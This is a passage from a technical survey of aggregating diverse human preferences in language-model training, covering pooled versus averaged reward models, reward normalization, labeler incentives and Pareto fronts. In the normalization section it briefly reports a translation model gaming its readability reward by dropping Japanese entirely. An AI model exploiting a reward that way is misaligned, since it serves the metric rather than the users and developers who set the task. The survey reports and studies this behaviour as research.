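The comparison is a weaker test of methods for preserving variety because it scores the average quality of the answers, which reward maximizers optimize directly, and gives no credit for covering more than one view. FlowRL was also the only variety-preserving method in the study, and it may not preserve variety very well. In a test by Sinha and colleagues on a grid with several equally good destinations, FlowRL ended up at only one of them, as GRPO did. The two families are also closer in theory than their names suggest. The derivation at the start of this section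 shows that FlowRL's target is the same distribution that a reward maximizer with a KL penalty and a uniform reference model would aim for.

MoReBench also has no groups with opposing scores. Each dilemma has one rubric and one judge, so any disagreement among people had already been combined into a single number before training began. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment*, the conference version of the study, says that its results don't make diversity unimportant, and that researchers should look at the rewards an evaluator gives before deciding whether a task needs it. For the blogger's dilemma, that would mean checking whether people who care most about loyalty, honesty or getting ahead would each give the compromise a good score.

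## Averaging separate rewards compared with fitting one reward to everyone

The company can average two reward models only if it knows which residents belong to which group. Many preference datasets don't record who made each comparison, so developers fit one reward model to everybody's comparisons. This pooled reward generally differs from the averaged reward, though it can look like an easier way to get it.

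In the divided town, A gets 61% of the votes against C. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled votes therefore scores A 0.45 above C, whereas the averaged reward puts A 1 above C. A and B still tie for first. At β = 1, a policy trained on the pooled reward gives C 24% of the time instead of 16%. If the town had a third group, the two rewards could also rank the options differently.

### Three kinds of reader

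*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example in which three equally common types of reader score summaries by length.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who love long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Readers who love short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Readers who slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Averaged reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
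| Pooled reward (short set to 0) | 0 | 0.013 | 0 |

The top two rows are the town's two groups with summary lengths in place of opinions. Averaging puts medium summaries last, but the pooled fit puts them first. When readers compare short with medium, those who love short summaries choose short 95.3% of the time and the other two types choose it 26.9% of the time, for 49.7% overall. Long summaries also win 49.7% of the time against medium ones, and short and long split the vote evenly.

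The reversal happens because votes understate strong preferences. A gap of 1 moves a reader's vote 23 points away from an even split, and a gap of 3 moves it only 45 points. Two readers with a mild preference for medium therefore narrowly outvote one reader whose preference for short is three times as strong.

Medium summaries lead by only 0.013 under the pooled reward, but strong optimization magnifies that lead. With a neutral reference model, the policy produces medium summaries 64% of the time at β = 0.01 and almost always at β = 0.001. A policy trained on the averaged reward would almost never produce one at either setting.

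The pooled result is not obviously worse. Medium summaries give every reader 1, while an even mix of short and long gives two types 2 and the third type 0, so a developer who cares most about the worst-off readers would also choose medium. But the pooled fit favors medium only by accident. If the third type scored medium at 0.9 instead of 1, short and long would each win 50.4% of their votes against medium, and medium would drop to last place.

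### Why a pooled fit ranks answers by win rate

Consider a single prompt with unlimited comparisons, and let each answer take any score. Write P(y over z) for the share of people who prefer y to z, and suppose the developer draws both answers in each comparison from a distribution D. The Bradley-Terry fit minimizes the average of −P(y over z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)). At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which gives

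E_z[σ(r(y) − r(z))] = E_z[P(y over z)],

where E_z averages over answers z from D. The left side is the overall win rate that the fitted model predicts for y. The right side is y's actual win rate, which is its Borda score. Since σ is an increasing function, the left side rises with r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score must also have a higher fitted score.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments in 1929. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the ranking result to RLHF.

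The fit matches each answer's overall win rate, but it can get individual pairs wrong. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers that beat one another in a circle, each winning two thirds of the votes against the next. To reproduce those votes, each answer's score would have to exceed the next by log 2, for a total of 3 log 2 around the circle, but the gaps around the circle always add up to zero. All three answers have an overall win rate of one half, so the fit gives them equal scores and predicts a tie for every pair.

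A larger network doesn't remove this error. Dong and colleagues prove that a pooled reward's excess loss has two parts, one from features too coarse to tell answers apart and one from votes that no single set of scores can reproduce. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because they expose more cycles in the votes. In experiments on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total was often lowest when the features had an intermediate level of detail.

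### The choice of alternatives

A win rate depends on the opponents. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of people score three answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Averaged reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Suppose the developer samples answers 1 and 2 equally often and answer 3 rarely. If answer 3 makes up 2% of the sample, the pooled fit ranks answer 2 first. At 4%, it ranks answer 1 first, because answer 1 wins 57% of its votes against answer 3 and answer 2 wins only 52%. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more comparisons in the same proportions wouldn't change either ranking. The averaged reward puts answer 2 first in both cases.

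Language models make this problem worse by producing the same answer in many wordings. Twenty paraphrases of answer 3 would raise its share of the sample without adding a new opinion. Halpern and colleagues describe weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closest to it, so that paraphrases share one weight. This requires the developer to choose a numerical measure of similarity between texts.

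Pooled rankings also depend on how consistently people choose. With the three answers sampled equally often, answer 1 ranks above answer 2. Halving everyone's scores would make their choices less consistent and reverse that order, but it would not change the order of the two answers' average scores.

### An example from survey data

Shirali and colleagues looked for such reversals in Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers divided respondents into those who were Republican or leaned Republican (45%), those who were Democratic or leaned Democratic (48%), and everyone else (7%). They assumed that the share of a group choosing an option is proportional to e raised to that group's score for it, and computed both rankings from these scores.

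The pooled ranking put "not too likely" first, although every group ranked it second or third. The averaged reward put "not at all likely" first, which Republicans ranked first and people with no party leaning ranked second. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability between options changed the pooled winner.

The researchers chose this question and a few others because the rankings differ. The pooled and averaged rankings agreed on most questions in the surveys, perhaps because the groups answered in similar ways. Changing how often each alternative is sampled could alter the pooled ranking in 306 of 1,519 questions and the top choice in 136. In half of those 306, moving 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking.

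The survey is only indirect evidence about chatbots, because a person who says "not too likely" is describing their own plans rather than the answer they want a model to give. The scores are also inferred from the shares, so the size of each gap depends on the assumed formula. The analysis does show that opinions as divided as those of real American voters can produce the reversal, but usually don't.

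### What anonymous votes cannot reveal

Better statistical methods can't recover the average reward from anonymous votes. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, everyone scores the first answer at 0.5. 90% of people score the second answer at 1, while the other 10% find it offensive and score it at −10. The second answer has the lower average, −0.1 against 0.5, but wins 56% of the votes. It would also win 56% in a population where everyone scored it 0.24 higher than the first, and there it would have the higher average. If each person votes once and anonymously, the two populations produce identical data.

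Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the average reward cannot be recovered from people's votes when they always pick the answer they score higher. Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any voting model in which the chance of a vote varies continuously with the gap in scores. One of their proofs starts with any population, adds a large group of indifferent people, and scales up everyone else's scores to keep the averages the same. As the indifferent group grows, the votes approach an even split whatever the averages are. Researchers have bounded how much average reward a policy can lose as a result, and voting rules differ in how close they come to the best possible bound.

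Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling does rank answers by their average score if each person's deviations from that average are independent across answers and follow the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every answer. Careless labeling fits these conditions fairly well. The divided town doesn't, because everyone who scores A above its average scores B below its average, and nobody deviates on C.

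Underweighting strong preferences can also be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences may be dangerous. In the example with the offensive answer, averaging the rewards protects a minority with a serious complaint, but it would also protect a minority with an extreme and unreasonable demand.

### Asking the same person again

The company can tell the two towns apart without knowing anyone's group if it asks each resident to compare A with B twice and can link the two answers. If the answers are independent, they match 96% of the time in the divided town but only half the time in the agreeable town, where everyone gives A and B equal scores.

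Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to correct the Bradley-Terry formula. If m is the average gap between two answers and V is the variance of the gap across people, the vote is approximately

σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) V.

When m is positive, σ″ is negative, so disagreement pulls the vote toward 50%. A model that ignores disagreement therefore underestimates the average gap. In the divided town, the average gap between A and C is 1, and A's true share of the vote is 61%. The uncorrected formula predicts 73%, and the corrected one, with V estimated by the researchers' method, predicts 59%.

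If every type of person labels every pair, a developer can learn the average reward exactly by fitting it to the unanimous votes alone, though this wastes the other labels. It works because, under the Bradley-Terry model, when K equally common types each vote once and all agree, the probability that they chose y₁ is σ(K × the average reward gap). Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any direct method (one that skips the reward model, like direct preference optimization) must discard all the votes on which people disagree if it is to learn the optimal policy from such data. Separate reward models can learn from every vote, because each is fit to only one type.

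They also tested the unanimity method on Llama-3-8B, with three simulated types of user who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on pooled labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the true average, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels. For direct preference optimization, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. Each unanimous label needed at least three votes, and more if the types disagreed at first, so the comparison doesn't show which method makes better use of a fixed labeling budget.

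Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, worked out how many times each person must vote on the same pair. The number grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference between two averages, and they prove that no method can do better. They study leaderboards of language models, but the same mathematics applies to answers.

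One of their methods converts each person's votes into a number and averages these numbers over people. With three votes each, a 3–0 record counts as 1.83 and a 2–1 record as 0.5, so consistent voters get more weight than they would in a simple vote count. In the summary example, the method still puts medium ahead of short with one or two votes per reader. Short's expected lead is 0.004 with three votes and 0.16 with ten, compared with a true lead of 0.33. Detecting the 0.004 lead would take a very large number of readers.

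In simulations, a variant that randomly varies how many votes it uses per person needed between 1 and 2.24 on average, though some people had to vote more often. Existing datasets have too few repeated votes even for this variant. Aiyer and Shao cite a release from the chatbot comparison site LM Arena with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each, and few of those would have been repeats of the same comparison. The theory also treats repeated votes as independent, but a person who remembers their earlier choice will probably repeat it, which would make their preference seem stronger than it is.

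Other kinds of data can also help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) estimates the average from anonymous choices and the time each one took. It uses a model from psychology in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold, so strong preferences tend to produce quick decisions. Halpern and colleagues describe asking people to pick the best of three answers, which can identify the full range of preferences under suitable assumptions. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines a further ambiguity in forced choices. A split vote may come from lasting differences between people or from people who have no preference but must choose anyway.

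### Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum

All of this matters only if a developer has reason to want the average. The best-known reason comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, derived a weighted sum from three premises about risky prospects:

1. Each person ranks prospects by their expected utility.
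2. Society also ranks prospects by an expected utility of its own.
3. If every person is indifferent between two prospects, so is society.

It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. The argument also applies to language models, because a policy is a risky prospect, a lottery over answers. By premise 3, two policies that give every group the same expected reward are equally good for society, so a policy's social value depends only on the list of the groups' expected rewards. By premise 2, a coin toss between two policies has a social value halfway between theirs, and by premise 1, each group's expected reward from the coin toss is halfway between its expected rewards from the two policies. A function that preserves halfway points like this is a weighted sum plus a constant.

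These premises don't require the weights to be equal. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* notes that the original theorem allows some people to count for more than others. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* points out that Harsanyi used the indifference version of the Pareto principle, which doesn't even rule out negative weights. Harsanyi got equal weights from a separate thought experiment, in which an impartial person chooses as though they were equally likely to be anyone in society.

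In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the premise that society should maximize an expected utility. In the town example, society could always give A, always give B, or toss a fair coin. The average is 2 in every case, so a society that follows Harsanyi is indifferent among the three policies. Diamond thought society should prefer the coin because it gives both groups a fair chance. No weighted sum can express that preference, since the coin's value always lies between the values of the two policies it mixes.

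Defenders of Harsanyi can reply that one group still gets everything whichever way a coin toss lands, and that if people care about fair procedures, their utilities should include that concern. This argument is weaker when a new coin toss decides a language model's response to each request. Over a year of use, each group gets the responses it wants about half the time, so the outcome itself is more equal.

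Someone who prefers the mixture for this reason can keep the premise that society maximizes expected utility and reject the premise about indifference. Suppose a model tosses a coin for each request, or the company tosses one coin before release and the model then always argues the winning side. Each group's expected reward is 2 either way, so Harsanyi's premises imply that the two are equally good. The previous section described how training on a tied average could drift to one side by luck, and that drift does not lower the average.

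A developer who cites Harsanyi to support averaging learned rewards also has to assume that Bradley-Terry scores match Harsanyi's utilities. Those utilities describe how people choose between gambles. On a scale from 0 to 4, a score of 1 for C would mean that a resident considers C exactly as good as a 25% chance of their favorite answer and a 75% chance of their least favorite. Bradley-Terry scores describe how consistently people choose between two definite answers, and nobody asked the residents about gambles.

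Harsanyi's theorem also becomes harder to apply when people disagree about facts. If group 1 thinks closing the street would help local shops and group 2 thinks it would ruin them, their scores reflect different predictions as well as different values. Economists have found that the theorem doesn't extend well to people who assign different probabilities to the same events.

### Which rules comparisons can support

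Shirali and colleagues give a different argument for a weighted sum. Even when each group has its own reward model, comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all of group 2's scores shouldn't change society's ranking of the answers.

Taking the minimum fails this test. With the original scores, the minimum is 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, so C wins. After the addition, group 2 scores the answers at 10, 14 and 11, the minimums become 4, 0 and 1, and A wins. The average rises by 5 for every answer, so the ranking by average stays the same. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a rule that combines the groups' scores for an answer and ranks consistently in this sense must be a weighted sum. They consider equal weights per person the natural choice, but say that this is a social question and that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged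 people more weight.

The proposition applies only to rules that rate an answer from that answer's scores alone. The Borda score also depends on the alternatives, and Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that it passes their test. A rule that protects the worst-off group's gain over the reference model also passes. Each group's expected rewards under the new policy and the reference model contain the same arbitrary constant, which cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other. The developer then has to settle only the scale of each group's scores.

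Halpern and colleagues reply that slightly richer data makes many other objectives possible. They report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the distribution of types in the population, and that a developer can then optimize any measure of social welfare. One such measure is the product of people's utilities, which ranks an answer worth 2 to everyone above an answer worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest, even though both answers have an average utility of 2.

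This reply is only partly right. More comparisons can reveal how many people have strong preferences and in which direction, but no number of comparisons can reveal the zero point of a person's reward scale, and a product or minimum of raw scores depends on that zero point. A developer who wants to combine rewards by product or minimum therefore needs a shared reference point, such as each group's reward before training or the quality labels that Fang and colleagues collect.

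### What separate reward models gain

If a company does want the average, learning a reward model for each group and then averaging them still has advantages over a pooled fit. If the members of each group share one set of scores, the Bradley-Terry model is correct within that group, so with enough data the scores don't depend on which alternatives the developer sampled. The average then reflects the size of the gaps between each group's scores, so readers who love short summaries count for more than readers who barely mind them.

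Separate models also let the company choose how much weight each group gets. In a pooled fit, a group's influence depends on how many comparisons its members submit. If group 1 supplied 60% of the town's comparisons, A would win 60% of the votes against B and get a pooled lead of 0.39, even if the two groups were the same size. With separate models, the company can see that group 1 is overrepresented among the labelers and still give each group half the weight.

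Separate models also preserve the groups' disagreement until their scores are averaged. Before training starts, the company can check which prompts the groups' models score differently, and it can later switch to another rule for combining the scores without collecting new comparisons. The pooled model allows neither, because the groups' scores can't be recovered from it.

In return, the company has to train and store several models and know who belongs to which group. If it draws the groups badly, the same problem recurs within them. For example, if group 1 contains both shopkeepers and cyclists, who want the street closed for quite different reasons, its reward model is fitted to their pooled preferences and ranks answers by how often they win within the group.

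## Weights, scales and the trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

A company that averages separate reward models has to choose a weight for each. Weights of one half treat the town's two groups equally only if a point means the same thing in both groups' scores.

### What a weight means

The weights in an averaged reward set an exchange rate between the groups' rewards. With weights w₁ and w₂, a one-point gain in group 2's reward offsets a loss of w₂/w₁ points in group 1's. If group 2's reward model starts giving scores twice as large, the same improvement for group 2 offsets twice as large a loss for group 1, even with the same weights.

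In the divided town, doubling group 2's scores changes the averages from 2, 2 and 1 to 2, 4 and 1.5. The company would get the same policy by leaving the scores alone, giving group 1 a weight of one third and group 2 two thirds, and multiplying β by two thirds. So rescaling one reward has the same effect as changing both the weights and the strength of optimization.

Bradley-Terry scores have a unit of sorts, since each point multiplies the odds of winning a comparison by e. But with large gaps, the scale depends on very rare votes. A gap of 4 means that members of group 2 pick A over B about once in 56 comparisons, and a gap of 8 means about once in 3,000. Fifty comparisons are too few to distinguish these gaps reliably. If a group has strong preferences but its labelers click the wrong button 2% of the time, those errors can halve its scores and therefore its influence.

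The table shows how a shift and a change of scale affect three ways of using the scores. The pointwise minimum gives each answer the lower of its two scores.

| | Original | Group 2's scores plus 3 | Group 2's scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 2's scores for A, B, C | 0, 4, 1 | 3, 7, 4 | 0, 8, 2 |
| Policy trained on the averaged reward, β = 1 | 42%, 42%, 16% | 42%, 42%, 16% | 11%, 82%, 7% |
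| Pointwise minimum for A, B, C | 0, 0, 1 | 3, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Favorite under the minimum | C | A | C |
| Group 2's ranking | B, C, A | B, C, A | B, C, A |

As before, a shift affects the policy optimized for the minimum but not the one optimized for the average. Doubling changes the policy optimized for the average, though this particular doubling doesn't change which option scores highest under the minimum. A rule that uses only each group's ranking is unaffected by either change, but it also ignores how strongly people feel, so it would treat C the same way if both groups scored it at 3.9.

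### Normalizing each reward

The usual remedy is to standardize each reward, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, before adding it to the others. Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards first and standardizes only the total.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when uncorrelated rewards are added before normalizing, the correlation between each reward and the advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second. Normalizing each reward before adding makes both correlations 0.71, and multiplying a reward by any positive number then has no effect.

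They tested this by training small models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and a more variable one for readability. Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. One output, a simple English paraphrase, scored 0.99 for readability. On the test set, the model's average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. A separate judge, GPT-4o-mini, preferred its translations to the untrained model's 36% of the time. With per-reward normalization, readability was 0.69 and accuracy 0.66, and the judge preferred the trained model's translations 69% of the time.

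The judge's verdicts are harder to interpret for another model, Qwen2.5-3B. Normalization left its accuracy at 0.67 and raised its readability only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the judge preferred it to the untrained model 89% of the time. The judge must have been responding mostly to something that neither reward measured well.

The GDPO method from Liu and colleagues uses the same per-reward normalization, then normalizes again across the whole training batch so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted outputs, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without division by the standard deviation learned to call tools about as well as ordinary GRPO but never produced the required format.

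*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the open-source training library TRL offers GDPO as a setting, and describes it as essential when rewards have very different scales. Later methods build on GDPO. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) reweights rewards according to how close each is to saturation, and becomes GDPO when the strength of that adjustment is zero. *CorrGRPO* (2026) accounts for correlations between rewards in the last normalization step, but claims only that this is compatible with GDPO, not that it always improves results.

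Scale also matters outside GRPO. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) describes a method that samples two answers, marks the one with the higher weighted score as better, and trains on that preference. Unless the rewards share a scale, the one that varies most determines which answer is marked better.

In the town example, suppose GRPO samples each of the three answers once. With the original scores, the advantages are 0.58 for A, 0.58 for B and −1.15 for C. If group 2's scores double, the advantages become −0.38, 1.13 and −0.76, so training now makes A, group 1's favorite, less likely. Normalizing each group's scores before combining them gives advantages of 0.32, 0.32 and −0.64, with or without the doubling.

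Normalization can also erase real differences in how much groups care. Suppose group 2 scored the answers at 0, 0.4 and 0.1, a tenth of the original values. Normalization would restore the tie between A and B, but we can't tell from the scores whether it should. If the scores are small because the labelers were careless, normalization corrects an error, but if they are small because group 2 hardly cares about the street, it gives a mild preference as much force as a strong one.

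Normalizing within each prompt also stops a group from counting for more on the prompts that matter most to it. The effect is most extreme with a sample of two answers, where any difference becomes −0.71 and +0.71. If the two answers are A and C, group 1 prefers A by 3 points and group 2 prefers C by 1, so the average favors A. After normalization the two groups cancel, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The effect is weaker with larger samples. Standardizing each reward once, over a large collection of prompts, avoids it because the gaps between answers can then stay larger on some prompts than on others.

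*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also describes GOPO, a method that goes further by ignoring the size of the scores and training only on each answer's rank. The argument is that reward models learn from comparisons, so only the order of their scores is trustworthy, and a gap of 0.6 may reflect a real difference in one place and nothing in another. If the company ranked the three answers separately for each group and added the ranks, every answer would get the same total, because the groups rank A and B in opposite order and both put C in the middle. Training would then leave C as common as A and B, although both groups dislike it almost as much as their last choice.

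### Using a bar instead of a weight

Putting rewards on a common scale doesn't guarantee that changing a weight will change behavior. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on math problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On AIME problems, lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, whether they trained with GRPO or GDPO. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

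They explain that a model tends to maximize an easy reward first, whatever its weight. Thinking of the weights as setting an exchange rate between rewards suggests the same thing. A new rate changes behavior only if it makes some available trade worthwhile, and shortening an answer apparently earned reward so easily that it remained worthwhile at half the rate.

They solved this by giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight of the length reward then had a steadier effect. The combined reward is no longer a weighted sum of the two original rewards, because a wrong answer gets no length reward, however short it is.

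Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, developed a smoother version of the same idea. For each reward, they choose a reference answer that is just good enough, and call an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score. They then train on the sum

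Σ log σ(r_k − r_ref,k).

If the judgments of an answer under the different rewards are independent, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good under all of them.

Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of clearing each of two bars, and another has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. Their raw scores have the same sum, so ordinary training treats them alike. Their chances of clearing both bars are 81% and about 45%, so at β = 1 the transformed sum favors the first by a factor of 1.8. The transformation also limits the benefit of improving an answer that is already good. Raising the chance of clearing a bar from 99% to 99.9% makes an answer about ten times as likely under raw scores, but only 1.01 times as likely after the transformation.

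Wang and colleagues tested this with a small PaLM 2 model, using one reward for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards. At every distance from the reference model, training on the transformed sum produced more answers that beat the starting model's median on both criteria. The gap was widest under strong optimization, where the raw sum suffered from overoptimization. The test somewhat favored the transformed sum, because an answer had to beat both medians to count as a success, which is what the transformed reward measures.

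Unlike an average, the transformed sum preserves some information about disagreement. With the bar at 3 for both groups and β at 1, the policy gives C 17% of the time in the divided town and 9% of the time in the agreeable town, where everyone scores the answers at 2, 2 and 1. Averaging would produce identical policies in the two towns.

The company still has to choose where to set the bar. If it moves the bar from 3 to 0, C becomes the most common answer in the divided town, at 35%. Wang and colleagues say the reference values take over the role of the weights. For harmlessness they used a stock refusal as the reference, which has an obvious meaning, but for helpfulness they used a percentile of the starting model's scores.

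Subtracting the reference score removes the arbitrary zero point, but the scale still matters. If group 2's scores and its reference score of 3 both double, the share of B rises from 41% to 91%. Wang and colleagues confirmed that subtraction without the log-sigmoid changes nothing, because it lowers the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount.

### The incentive to exaggerate

If larger scores bring more influence, people have a reason to exaggerate. When group 2 doubles its scores at β = 1, its expected reward, measured by its true preferences, rises from 1.84 to 3.35, while group 1's falls to 0.51. If group 1 then doubles its scores too, the policy gives A and B 47% each and C 6%, the same result as halving β. This does little harm in the example, but a company that had chosen β to prevent overoptimization would no longer control its effective value.

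Labelers usually submit comparisons instead of scores, so they would exaggerate by choosing more consistently than their real preferences warrant. Group 2, for example, could agree never to pick A over B.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training procedure strategyproof if no labeler can expect to get a policy they truly like better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the other labelers do. A weaker version allows a labeler to gain at most ε by misreporting. Averaging the town's scores isn't strategyproof.

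*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) shows in experiments with Llama-2-7B that participants can gain by misreporting, on both an assistant task and a summarization task. It also proposes a mechanism under which telling the truth is always the best strategy. Economists usually achieve this by charging each participant for the loss their report causes everyone else. That could work for several firms training a shared model, but a company seems unlikely to bill residents for their opinions about a street.

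Normalization stops a group from gaining by multiplying all its scores, but the group can still cheat in other ways. Suppose GRPO samples each answer once and normalizes each group's scores separately. If group 2 exaggerates its liking for C by scoring it at 2, the advantages become 0.12 for A and 0.20 for B, instead of the tie that honest scores would give. With strong optimization, B's small lead could decide the outcome.

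### The Pareto front

Once the company has settled on a scale, it can see the available trade-offs before choosing weights by plotting each possible policy as a point whose coordinates are the two groups' expected rewards. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good for every group and better for at least one. The Pareto front is the set of points that no available policy dominates.

In the town, always answering A gives the point (4, 0), always answering B gives (0, 4) and always answering C gives (1, 1). Mixing the three answers in different proportions fills in the triangle between these points. The front is the straight edge from (4, 0) to (0, 4). Always answering C isn't on the front, because tossing a fair coin between A and B gives an average of (2, 2), which is higher in both coordinates.

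A policy on the front can still be very unfair, since always giving A is just as Pareto-optimal as the even split. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, criticize fixed weights as sensitive and often subjective, and use a formula to recalculate the weights at each step. They prove that training approaches a Pareto stationary point, where no small change to the model improves every reward, which is a necessary condition for being on the front. Even a policy that reaches the front could be anywhere between (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the formula would have decided how to divide the benefit between the groups.

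### Do weighted sums miss part of the front?

Many papers say that weighted sums can't find every Pareto-optimal policy. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says they inherently fail on concave fronts, which bend inward, where only the endpoints ever have the highest weighted score. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) says they can't recover policies in the non-convex regions of the front.

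In the town example, this happens if the company may only choose a model that always gives the same answer. The points (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1, 1) are all Pareto-optimal, since no single answer dominates another. But C's weighted average is always 1, while the better of A and B always averages at least 2, so no choice of weights selects C.

If the company may use any randomized policy, the problem disappears. Take two policies, π and π′, and suppose the company uses π with probability λ for each request and π′ otherwise. The result is itself a policy, and its expected reward for each group k is

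λ · E_π[r_k] + (1 − λ) · E_π′[r_k].

If two points are attainable, every point on the straight line between them is attainable too. This makes the attainable set convex, so its front can't bend inward. Every point on the edge of a convex set lies on a straight line that has the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives the weights for which the point is optimal. The same argument holds for more than two rewards, with a plane in place of the line.

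*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves that weighted sums recover the entire front if the model can represent every distribution over answers and training finds the optimum for each set of weights. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) proves full coverage for training with a KL penalty, where the front consists of expected rewards minus the penalty. Lee and colleagues say that weighted sums reach only the points on the front that are optimal for some set of weights, and that these make up the whole front if mixing two available policies always gives another available policy. They call this condition an idealization for any single model.

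The two sides are mostly talking about different sets. Gu and colleagues object to choosing training examples by weighted score, and instead pick the examples closest to a preferred direction in the space of rewards. Each example is a single fixed answer, so the front they are discussing can be concave. Bao and colleagues correctly say that weighted sums find only points on the convex hull of the attainable set, but this excludes nothing if the set is already convex. They also object that a weighted sum lets a high helpfulness score make up for a serious safety violation, which doesn't depend on the shape of the front. If the company thinks no amount of helpfulness should make up for such a violation, it needs a constraint or a threshold.

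A real network can't represent every distribution, so its front may have some concave parts. A model that always gives its most likely answer can't randomize on a given prompt. But residents will word their question in many ways, and such a model could argue for closing the street when the question is worded one way and against it when it's worded another. Averaged over many prompts, its attainable set could be close to convex again.

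Nonlinear utilities can also make a front concave, depending on where the nonlinearity is applied. If residents dislike gambling on individual replies, the company can transform each reply's score. This produces another reward model, so the attainable set remains convex. Suppose a reply scored 0 is worth nothing to a resident, and a reply scored 1 is worth more than half as much as one scored 4. Then C beats the coin toss, and equal weights on the transformed scores will select it.

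The result is different if a group's benefit depends nonlinearly on its expected reward. Some users need consistency and get much less than half the benefit from a model that gives the answer they want half the time. If the benefit is the square of the expected reward, always answering A gives (16, 0), always answering B gives (0, 16) and the even split gives (4, 4). This front bends inward, so maximizing a weighted sum of benefits always leads to one of its ends.

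Even with a convex set, weights may fail to pick out a particular policy. At equal weights in the town, every mixture of A and B has the same average reward, 2. At any other weights, the only optimal policy is to choose A every time or B every time. Someone who trained without a KL penalty on many pairs of weights would get almost only these two extremes, and could easily conclude that the front was concave when it is straight. The KL penalty solves this by giving each pair of weights a single optimum, but it also moves the policy slightly inside the front of raw rewards. At β = 1 and equal weights, each group gets 1.84 instead of 2.

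### Tracing the front

Training a separate model for each set of weights takes a lot of compute. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) proposes training only one model per reward, all from the same starting point, and averaging their parameters. Changing the proportions in this average gives a range of models with no further training. Without such a range, engineers fix the trade-off before anybody can see the alternatives, which Rame and colleagues considered a serious drawback.

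The method depends on two hypotheses. The first is that a merged model scores at least as high on every reward as the corresponding average of the separate models' scores. Randomly choosing one of the separate models for each request would achieve that average, so it is a natural minimum. The second is that the merged models cover the Pareto front. Neither is obvious, because networks are highly nonlinear, and Rame and colleagues proved only that both hold approximately in a simplified case that applies when the models' parameters stay close together.

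They tested the method on LLaMA-7B with pairs of reward models for summarizing news and Reddit posts, answering technical questions, writing film reviews and acting as an assistant. The merged models did better than the straight line between the two separate models, as the first hypothesis predicts. For the two summarization tasks, they also trained models on a range of weighted sums and measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. Merging needed only two training runs and came close to matching the weighted sums, with areas of 0.367 against 0.340 on news and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts.

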